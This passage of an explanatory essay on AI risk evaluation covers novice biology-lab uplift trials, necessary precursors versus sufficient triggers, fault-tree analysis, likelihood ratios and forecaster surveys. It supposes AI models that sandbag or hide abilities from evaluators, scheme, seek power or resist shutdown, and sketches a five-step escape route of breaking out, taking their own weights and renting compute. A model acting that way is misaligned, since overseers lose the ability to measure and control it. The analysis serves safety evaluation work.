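| Median forecast, whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% statistical power, which is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. At the success rate they saw, they had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from roughly 7% to 12%. They had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%. Active Site says that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

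The results for partial progress are somewhat different. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

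The other laboratory trials have been tiny. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a standard three-day procedure to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed it, against one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so even these numbers are hard to interpret. A comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

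Researchers have found that AI helps much more with tasks that involve no hands-on work. The same comparison lists a 2026 study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. UK AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, but it has not published the figures needed to compare those results with Active Site's trial.

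Some developers still rely on written plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

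Choosing a task of the right difficulty is hard in all these trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easier task leaves little room for the AI to make a difference. But in Active Site's trial almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, so the researchers could hardly tell the groups apart. Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop formal significance tests and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps. That would teach researchers more about how uplift works, but it might not persuade the sceptics Righetti hoped to convince, since they could dispute the interpretation of every case.

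### How far a null result reaches

Active Site's trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

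Later models could also do better by helping more people choose the right materials and method. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make these choices before starting the practical work, and could do so entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks show that only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the practical part was 21% on the original count, but could have been as high as 41% counting only those 29.

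People who chose well may also have been better at practical work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they can't know how the others would have done with the right materials. Still, the reanalysis matters because a better model could remove the obstacle if novices failed because of the AI's bad advice, but might not help them much if they failed because they were clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Some scientists at SecureBio doubt that clumsiness protects against misuse anyway. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

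Forecasters expected slower change. After learning the result, the median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasters had just overestimated the effect of AI and may have overcorrected. Only a new trial can show whether they did, and Active Site intends to run more.

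A positive result would stay informative for longer than a null result, which becomes less informative with each new model release. If one model can bring novices through the whole process, a more capable successor presumably can too, unless its safeguards prevent it. SecureBio adds that a trial with slightly wrong settings, such as too few participants or too little time, can miss a real effect, and people may then mistake the trial's inability to detect a risk for evidence that there is none.

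### Whether proof can come in time

While Active Site's trial was running, companies launched four new frontier models. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, but a trial like this takes many weeks to run, after months of preparation. Righetti doesn't think money is the main difficulty. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti estimates for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions, and companies soon need new benchmarks because models now beat most of them within months. People are scarcer than money, and four of them worked on the trial full-time for more than a year.

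Righetti proposes that researchers run a trial perhaps every six months, with several models at once, instead of one for each release. They would use it to check whether the quicker tests still predict what happens in a laboratory. Companies would keep using the quick tests for each new model. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests using such studies periodically to assess the general level of risk. Trials with experts would be harder to run than trials with novices, because it is harder to recruit teams of experts and to define success when they are designing something new. Righetti therefore wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

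Even a clear positive result would not prove that a catastrophe was coming. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other participants succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled the forecast risk because an attacker would still face obstacles that the trial leaves out.

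The gold-standard trial therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of a sufficient trigger, but it could be sufficient evidence for the smaller claim that a model gives novices a dangerous skill. That may be enough to justify costly action. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. At those minimums, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk amounts to an expected 400 deaths or $4 billion in damage in a single year.

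Stronger proof than this would require an actual attack, and SecureBio doubts that even an attack would be conclusive. The first attackers to benefit from AI will probably be people who could almost have managed without it, so investigators would have to show that the AI's help had been decisive. In earlier biological attacks, investigators took years to work out what had happened.

Proof can also arrive too late, because safeguards can take months to build. Righetti therefore separates developing safeguards from relying on them. Companies should develop them before any trial shows an urgent need, and preferably try them out early, so they have time to reduce how many harmless questions the safeguards block. They can also switch safeguards on as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. On this view, a precursor is enough reason to start preparing, and the trial serves to justify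 the more burdensome steps.

Righetti accepts that companies will sometimes release a model and learn from the next trial that its safeguards were too weak. METR's post defends this as tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company can tighten them if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

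## Why necessity seems easier to argue, and the case that it is not

Righetti's sceptics can question whether a model is dangerous by naming one more step at which its users might fail. People who argue from a necessary precursor have the same advantage, since they need to show only that one step is missing. But they also have to be sure that nobody could succeed without that step.

Someone can show that a danger is present by finding one route to the harm and showing that every link in it holds. Showing that the danger is absent requires finding a broken link in every route. Necessity is therefore easier to argue than sufficiency when there is only one route, but it can be harder when there are several or when nobody knows how many there are. A successful test also proves more than a failed one, which tends to help people who argue that a model can do something.

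### One missing link

Suppose an AI could escape its developer's control only by copying itself to an outside computer. It would have to break out of the restricted environment in which it runs, get hold of its own weights, move them out of the company, rent a computer powerful enough to run them, and keep paying for it. If evaluators give it an 80% chance of managing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of managing all five is

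0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The whole plan will probably fail even though each step will probably succeed. Countermeasures lower its chance of success further. If there is an even chance that the hosting company would find and delete the copy in time, the chance of a lasting escape falls to about 0.16. Anyone who claims that the AI can escape has to defend all five steps and explain why nobody would stop it, while someone who claims that it can't may concede four steps and focus on the one where their evidence is strongest.

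The size of this advantage depends on whether the steps are independent. An AI that is good enough at hacking to break out may also be good enough to steal its own weights. If one general skill determined success at all five steps, the chance of managing them all would be 0.8. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models might go from having few of the precursor abilities to having all of them after a small increase in scale. When abilities emerge together, the chance of a complete chain is higher than the product of the chances for each step.

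### More than one route

So far there has been only one way to escape. Now suppose there are two ways to automate AI research. An AI might combine multi-day engineering with good research judgement. Or the swarm of weaker copies mentioned earlier might divide the work and try so many ideas that an automatic scoring system could pick out the good ones. None of the four abilities (engineering, judgement, dividing the work and scoring ideas) is necessary, because each is needed for only one of the two ways. A model with no research judgement, for example, could still succeed by dividing the work and scoring the ideas.

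Safety engineers handle such cases with fault-tree analysis, which dates from the early 1960s. It starts from a system failure and works back to the combinations of basic events that would produce it. US aviation and nuclear power regulators require it. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small tree for the presence of the COVID-19 virus in a workplace. The virus can get in if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects the infection, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails.

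A cut set is a set of basic events that causes the failure if they all occur. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The workplace tree has two minimal cut sets, one for the worker and one for the object. Each pairs a hazard with a failed safeguard, so a sufficiency claim must account for countermeasures as well as abilities.

If none of the events in a path set occurs, the failure cannot happen. The workplace tree has four minimal path sets, and each contains one event from the worker's side and one from the object's side. Perfect screening of workers would not rule out the failure, because the virus could still arrive on an object.

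The research example has the same shape:

| Type of set | What it means here | The sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal cut sets | Having all of these abilities is enough for automated research | Engineering and judgement; division and scoring |
| Minimal path sets | Lacking all of these abilities is enough to rule it out | Engineering and division; engineering and scoring; judgement and division; judgement and scoring |

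A necessary precursor is a path set with one member, and a sufficient trigger is a cut set with one member. The research example has neither, so to be reassured, evaluators would have to show that a model lacks two abilities, such as judging experiments and dividing up the work.

When a danger can arise by several routes, multiplying probabilities can weaken the case for safety. Suppose there are three separate routes, each with five links, and every link holds independently with probability 0.8. Each route has a 67% chance of failing because at least one link breaks. But the chance that all three fail is only about 30%, so the danger is probably present.

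But routes often share links. If all three needed the same rented computer, the lack of that computer would again be enough to block them all. The best candidates for necessary precursors are abilities or resources that every route requires.

Finding them requires a map of the routes, and developers may not have one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that a safety case, unlike a fault tree, doesn't aim to map every way a harm could occur. A safety case is an argument for a claim, so even a perfectly robust one may leave paths unexplored. The paper recommends modeling the risks separately and using that model as evidence in the safety case. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap in tests for chemical and biological risks, which generally assess one AI tool at a time although real work might involve several. It is unclear whether the results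 underestimate or overestimate the danger.

### Routes nobody has listed

Evaluators can only look for broken links in routes they have thought of. Let N be a supposedly necessary precursor of the danger D, and let u be the probability that there is a working route to D that doesn't need N. Then

u ≤ P(D) ≤ P(N) + u

P(D) is at least u because one working route is enough for D. It can't exceed P(N) + u because every working route either needs N or doesn't. If N is necessary, u is zero, which gives the earlier limit P(D) ≤ P(N).

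Better tests for N can reduce P(N), but they do not reveal other routes to D. Suppose evaluators see a 5% chance that a model has N and a 10% chance of a working route without it. The probability of D is between 10% and 15%. If further tests prove that the model lacks N, the probability is still 10%, unless the result also makes the other routes less likely.

Nobody knows how to measure u. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) defend inability arguments in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, but they call uncertainty about whether developers have identified all the relevant risks "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give a reason to expect that developers will miss some risks. AI models learn from different material than people do, and in different ways. A language model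 also trained on genomes might notice a biological threat that no human expert had considered.

Still, a gap in the list isn't evidence that a dangerous route exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about gaps in testing, which create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. The true value of u may be tiny, but someone who relies on a necessary precursor has to give a reason for thinking so, and tests for the precursor don't provide one.

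### Demonstrating an ability and proving its absence

Calling N necessary for danger is equivalent to calling its absence sufficient for safety. Logical form alone therefore can't make sufficiency claims harder to defend than necessity claims, and any advantage necessity claims have must come from the evidence people can collect.

It is easier to collect evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* that developers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to perform a range of relevant tasks. One success can be enough. But even if the model fails many times, a better prompt might have helped, or an advanced model might have been pretending to be unable to do the tasks.

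SecureBio warned that test scores usually give only a lower bound on ability, but ruling out a danger requires an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations can't provide an upper bound at all. They cite a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. The same model, given better tools and instructions by Google's Project Naptime, exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts, so the original 5% was far below its limit.

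Near misses are also hard to interpret. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it might pick up the missing skill from material a user includes in the conversation.

The problem is harder if a model hides its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses abilities to tell things apart. If a model can draw every distinction that its evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability then doesn't help, though a more discerning evaluator might. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model is cooperating.

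Even if a model is cooperative, a clean test record may be weak evidence that it is acceptable when the harm is rare. Suppose an unacceptable model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses and an acceptable model once in 200,000. In 1,000 tests, the unacceptable model has a 99.0% chance of doing nothing harmful and the acceptable one a 99.5% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. A single harmful act would be stronger evidence, because the unacceptable model is about twice as likely to produce one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that as a harm becomes rarer, the evidence from a clean record approaches zero, while the evidence from one observed harm does not.

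Many researchers accept that the tests have this weakness. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, states that tests can't yet rule out that an AI system has a given harmful ability.

Developers have still relied on upper bounds, which have become harder to find. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a researcher at METR, describes this problem in the case of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, but the top of the 95% interval was 60 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. The model had also maxed out Anthropic's tests of its ability to automate research, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague,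 and they said no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

The METR researcher doubts that harder benchmarks will solve the problem for long. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also master the tasks before anyone had finished making them.

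A demonstration is good evidence that a model has an ability, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a demonstration reveals little about whether the model would attempt the task outside the test, how reliably it would succeed, or whether the conditions of its use would allow any harm. People who argue that a model is dangerous can therefore prove each step of their argument more easily than their opponents can disprove it, but they have more steps to prove.

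### What precursor tests assume

For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions much like those of Balesni and colleagues: evaluators have considered every way to cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous one, and elicitation was adequate. The second assumption is a claim of necessity, and it is false if a model can do the dangerous task in a way evaluators didn't expect.

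Predicting that a *future* model will be safe because today's model lacks the precursors takes seven assumptions:

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Might become justifiable for misuse, but not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| The test tasks measure the precursors well | Much the same difficulties as with existing models |
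| The precursors are necessary for the danger | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | Much the same difficulties as with existing models |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to act in | Nobody can robustly justify this |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible if developers report honestly |
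| Evaluators can forecast accurately from the results | Nobody has a track record yet |

Barnett and Thiergart do accept that some abilities predictably come before others. A model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a complicated back door in code.

Their companion paper describes three ways a precursor plan could turn out. Developers test at intervals, and each clean result is supposed to make further scaling safe until the next test. In the intended scenario, a test catches the precursor and developers add safeguards before the danger arrives. In a worse one, the danger follows the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test. More frequent testing might prevent this. In the last scenario, the precursor appears together with the danger or never appears, so developers get no warning period. Of these failures, only a danger that arrives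 without its precursor would disprove the claim that the precursor is necessary.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse, because evaluators only have to find every route that an attacker could find and get at least as much out of the model. Attackers can't use an ability that nobody can draw out. Evaluators may also have access to versions without safety training, and permission to fine-tune them, which most attackers lack. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and a well-funded government might outperform the evaluators anyway. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats, so they are less pessimistic only about what evaluators could do in principle.

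An AI acting on its own might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit, so it isn't enough for evaluators to be better than human attackers at eliciting them. Fine-tuning a model on good examples may stop it from sandbagging, but nobody can supply examples of a type of software flaw that nobody has discovered. Tests on a finished model may also come too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or while its developer uses it internally. Two years later, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reported that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it was hard to set confident limits on the risk even for a period of months.

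Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep testing, but they also want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They recommend setting red lines far more cautiously than would be necessary if tests were reliable. In their view, a developer must act on an alarming result at the latest, and shouldn't count on getting one before a catastrophe.

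### How defenders of inability arguments reply

Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest routes, which require the least sophisticated abilities, and don't expect developers to list them all. For example, evaluators might test whether an AI can help a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If it can't, it probably can't help with anything more demanding. In the formula, this is an argument that u is small, because any route left off the list is likely to be harder than those on it. The argument holds as long as the same things are easy for AI models as for people, and Barnett and Thiergart worry that they may not be.

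Goemans and colleagues also divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which developers can test for, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. These categories cover every attack, but nobody can test for the unforeseen ones. Developers would instead watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appeared, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come too quickly for developers to respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot effectively withdraw a model whose weights are public.

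Clymer and colleagues offer a better answer to the problem of unlisted routes. They compare an inability argument to being sure that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, which doesn't require a list of ways to steal diamonds. The early model GPT-2 was so weak that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any means. Developers can estimate how far a model is from being dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues call the margin of safety, by testing it on easier versions of the dangerous task. They accept that the people looking for dangerous routes will miss some, and ask only that these people be about as good at finding routes as the model's users and the model itself.

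The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong enough on their own to justify a release, but rate them as weak for more capable systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also expects these arguments to fail eventually. Developers would then have to argue that a model reliably won't cause harm even though it could.

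Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how hard it can be to defend a necessity claim. The company argued that a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) to cause severe harm, so a model lacking either would be safe. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument and looking for routes to harm that required neither ability. They found that the literature Google DeepMind cited supported, at most, the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that the "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

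The test results were similarly limited. Barrett and colleagues judged them moderate evidence that the model did poorly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the two abilities in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a version of the same safety case that relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. Many objections that would defeat a safety case based only on inability matter less in this version, and the paper argues that there is a strong case for removing the inability argument.

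### Three grounds for calling a precursor necessary

Some necessity claims, like the earlier one about scheming, are true by definition, so no experiment could refute them. The scheming claim covers every route, even those nobody has thought of, but only because the precursor includes every possible way of scheming. Evaluators still have to show that the model can't scheme in any of those ways, so they face the problem of unlisted routes again when they design the test.

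Claims based on physical constraints are different because they hold however clever the AI is. An AI can't copy itself to a machine that has too little storage for its weights, and nobody can start an epidemic without a pathogen. But these constraints mostly concern materials and equipment, so they are more useful to a government deciding what to guard than to a developer deciding whether one model is safer than another.

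Most proposed precursors are based on a pattern seen in past models. For example, models have so far learned to write simple programs before complicated ones, and people expect this to continue. Such precursors can distinguish between models and may give real warning. But claims that they are necessary are also the easiest to overturn, because future models may not develop as past ones did, and a new training method could change the order.

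Evaluators can make any of these claims easier to defend by choosing a less demanding ability. If they claim that automated research requires the ability to finish three-day engineering tasks, critics can object that thousands of copies of a weaker AI might share the work. It is much harder to dispute that automated research requires the ability to finish five-minute programming tasks. An AI that can do the three-day tasks can presumably do the five-minute ones, so if the first ability is necessary, the second is too.

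The price is that meeting the easier condition reveals less. If N is necessary for D, then

P(D | N) = P(D) / P(N)

where P(D | N) is the probability of D once evaluators know that the model has N. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that a new model can automate research. If they were 95% sure that it could do the five-minute tasks, finding that it can raises the probability only to 10.5%. If they saw a 20% chance that it could do the three-day tasks, finding that it can raises the probability to 50%.

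It would be extremely reassuring if a model failed the five-minute tasks, but the models people worry about pass them. To take an extreme case, automated research indisputably requires electricity, but every model in use has it, so this requirement doesn't help identify dangerous models.

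## The case for treating both as matters of degree

Few of the signs that developers watch for are strictly necessary or sufficient. Most routes to automated AI research may require the ability to do engineering projects that last days, even if one or two don't, and an AI that trained a better successor on its own might have succeeded by luck. Developers could instead score each sign by how much it should change their estimate of the danger. A critic who argues that a swarm of weaker copies could do the research without the precursor would then have to say how likely the swarm is to work, because the mere possibility would no longer discredit the precursor.

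### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the danger is present than if it is absent. Each sign has two, one for its presence and one for its absence. For a sign E and a danger D,

LR₊ = P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

LR₋ = P(not E | D) / P(not E | not D)

People can update an estimate by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio for what they observed. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. An observation with a ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 19, or a chance of about 9.5%.

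If a sign is strictly necessary, P(E | D) is 1, so LR₋ is zero and the sign's absence reduces any estimate to zero. If a sign is strictly sufficient, P(E | not D) is zero and LR₊ is infinite. People would very probably see a nearly necessary sign if the danger were present, and would very rarely see a nearly sufficient sign if the danger were absent.

Doctors call these quantities sensitivity and specificity. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. A nearly necessary sign is like a highly sensitive test, and a nearly sufficient sign is like a highly specific one. According to *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology*, highly sensitive tests with a small negative likelihood ratio (LR₋) are best for ruling a disease out, and highly specific tests with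 a large positive likelihood ratio (LR₊) are best for ruling it in. An LR₊ above 10 or an LR₋ below 0.1 counts as strong evidence.

Medical students learn these rules as the mnemonics SPIN and SNOUT. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* argues that they can mislead doctors who forget how common the disease is. Sensitivity is the chance that an ill person tests positive, but a doctor wants to know the chance that a person with a given result is ill. Evaluators similarly need a starting estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous before they can interpret a test.

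### A worked example

Suppose evaluators start with a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, as if they had drawn it at random from 20,000 models of which 1,000 are dangerous. A precursor appears in 98% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones. A trigger appears in 30% of the dangerous models and 0.5% of the safe ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Sign | Dangerous models with it | Safe models with it | LR₊ | LR₋ | Estimate if present | Estimate if absent |
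| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precursor | 980 of 1,000 | 11,400 of 19,000 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 7.9% | 0.26% |
| Trigger | 300 of 1,000 | 95 of 19,000 | 60 | 0.70 | 76% | 3.6% |

Finding the precursor barely changes the estimate, because most of the 12,380 models that have it are safe. Its absence is very reassuring, since only 20 of the 7,620 models without it are dangerous. Finding the trigger raises the estimate a lot, because three quarters of the models that show it are dangerous, but its absence is little reassurance, since 700 of the 1,000 dangerous models don't show it.

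The strong conclusions depend on how common the exceptions are. If 10% of dangerous models lacked the precursor instead of 2%, a model without it would still have a 1.3% risk of being dangerous, five times as high. If 2% of safe models showed the trigger instead of 0.5%, seeing it would raise the estimated risk to only 44%. These small percentages are the hardest to estimate, and unlisted routes to the danger would increase the share of dangerous models that lack the precursor.

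So far the evaluators have known for certain whether a model has the precursor. Now suppose that their test misses the ability one time in five but never reports it in a model that lacks it. Then 216 dangerous models test negative, 20 because they lack the precursor and 196 because the test missed it. Since 9,880 safe models also test negative, a negative result leaves a risk of about 2.1%, eight times the earlier 0.26%.

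Evaluators would gain almost nothing here by proving that the precursor was strictly necessary, which would only bring the figure down to 2.0%. They would do better to improve their elicitation. (A positive result still means 7.9%, because the test misses the same share of dangerous and safe models. If dangerous models were more likely to sandbag, it would miss more of them, and a negative result would be even less reassuring.)

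Evaluators can also learn more from a score than from a pass or fail. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, explains that each range of results can have its own ratio. A model that fails every three-day task could then count as safer than one that narrowly fails.

It is less clear whether evaluators can reuse a likelihood ratio for later models. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* describes these ratios as largely independent of how common a disease is, so doctors can apply them in different settings. But *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* says that they vary with the setting, the patients and the tests the patients have already had. AI models change much faster than patients do. If 95% of safe models eventually had the precursor, its presence would raise the estimate only from 5% to 5.1%, and its absence would lower it to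 2.1%, even if evaluators detected the precursor perfectly.

### Several signs at once

Doctors can combine a series of tests by multiplying the starting odds by each test's likelihood ratio. This is valid only if the test results are independent among ill people and among healthy people. Otherwise doctors count some of the same evidence twice.

Suppose evaluators look for three precursors, each with the rates in the table. If the precursors are independent in this sense, finding all three raises the estimate from 5% to about 19%. But if all three reflect one general skill and always appear together, finding all three is no more informative than finding one, and the estimate rises only to 7.9%.

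The error is much larger when all three are absent. Treating them as independent would put the risk at about 1 in 150,000, but the risk is about 1 in 380 if they always appear together.

Real precursors probably fall somewhere in between. The correct ratio for a second precursor, N₂, compares only models that already have the first, N₁:

P(N₂ | N₁ and D) / P(N₂ | N₁ and not D)

If 99% of dangerous models with N₁ also have N₂, and 90% of safe models with N₁ do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Finding N₂ in a model with N₁ then raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 7.9% to 8.6%.

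Test results can be correlated even when the abilities being tested aren't. Poor prompts may lower a model's score on every test, and a model that sandbags on one test may sandbag on all of them. A long list of failed tests can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Evidence that separates explanations

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when a report fits several explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, recommends a method in its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts with different perspectives first list the possible hypotheses together, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. They then list the evidence and draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. They use it to judge the "diagnosticity" of each piece of evidence,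 which is how much it helps them tell the hypotheses apart.

Evaluators could use such a matrix when a model fails a test for a precursor:

| Observation | The model lacks the ability | Elicitation was poor | The model is sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It fails the standard test | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| It still fails with better prompts and tools | Expected | Less likely | Expected |
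| It passes after brief fine-tuning on a few good examples | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible |

The first failure is consistent with all three explanations. The second is evidence against poor elicitation, but the model could still either lack the ability or be hiding it. Success after fine-tuning is evidence against inability, although the fine-tuning might have taught the model the ability.

Each comparison between two columns expresses a likelihood ratio in words, so the method is useful to people who distrust numerical estimates. They still have to think of the right hypotheses.

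### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters to put numbers on such judgements. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and studied the most promising ones in more detail.

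Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then said how likely some of the events were and how much each would change their estimates of the risk of extinction. Their starting estimates averaged 0.25% for the superforecasters and 17% for the experts. The table shows the average answers, with each update as a multiple of the starting estimate.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: update | Experts: chance of event | Experts: update |
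| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | × 13.4 | 37% | × 1.9 |
| By 2030, experts or developers conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI was deceptive | 32% | × 3.2 | 66% | × 1.1 |
| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 39% | × 1.9 | 25% | × 0.8 |
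| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | × 2.4 | 54% | × 1.4 |

The figure of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, whose probability that AI causes extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10% if the event occurred. The other seven would on average hardly change their estimates. The outlier gave the event a 0.5% chance. Together, these estimates imply that it would occur in half of the futures where AI causes extinction and in about 0.45% of the others. For this person the event has an LR₊ of about 111 and an LR₋ of about 0.5, so it is nearly sufficient but far from necessary.

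The experts' updates are more modest. Multiplying an estimate of 17% by 1.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If nobody had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, the experts would multiply their estimate by 0.6, a ratio of about 0.56. By the standard doctors use, neither result is strong evidence. The experts' largest update, a factor of 4.2, was for a world in 2070 with heavy spending on AI, expert agreement that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. Those conditions almost describe the danger itself, so they would be a poor early warning.

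McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters about combinations of four signs: the first, third and fourth events in the table, and AI unintentionally killing more than a million people, followed by an ineffective global response. If all four occurred, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 10.7, and if none did, by 0.3. The last sign alone had an average update of 23. Multiplying the four separate updates would instead give more than 1,400, which would raise a starting estimate of 0.25% to well over 100%. The comparison is rough because the average starting estimate had risen to 0.94% by the second survey, and outliers had inflated some of the separate averages. But it shows that multiplying updates can give far too high an estimate when signs overlap.

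An earlier project by the same institute brought together 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists among its best questions whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics were looking for a trigger. Theoretical arguments did not move them, but they would become more worried if someone demonstrated these abilities. The worried group was looking for a missing precursor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that a negative finding would reassure them, because AI would have improved for years without the abilities becoming apparent.

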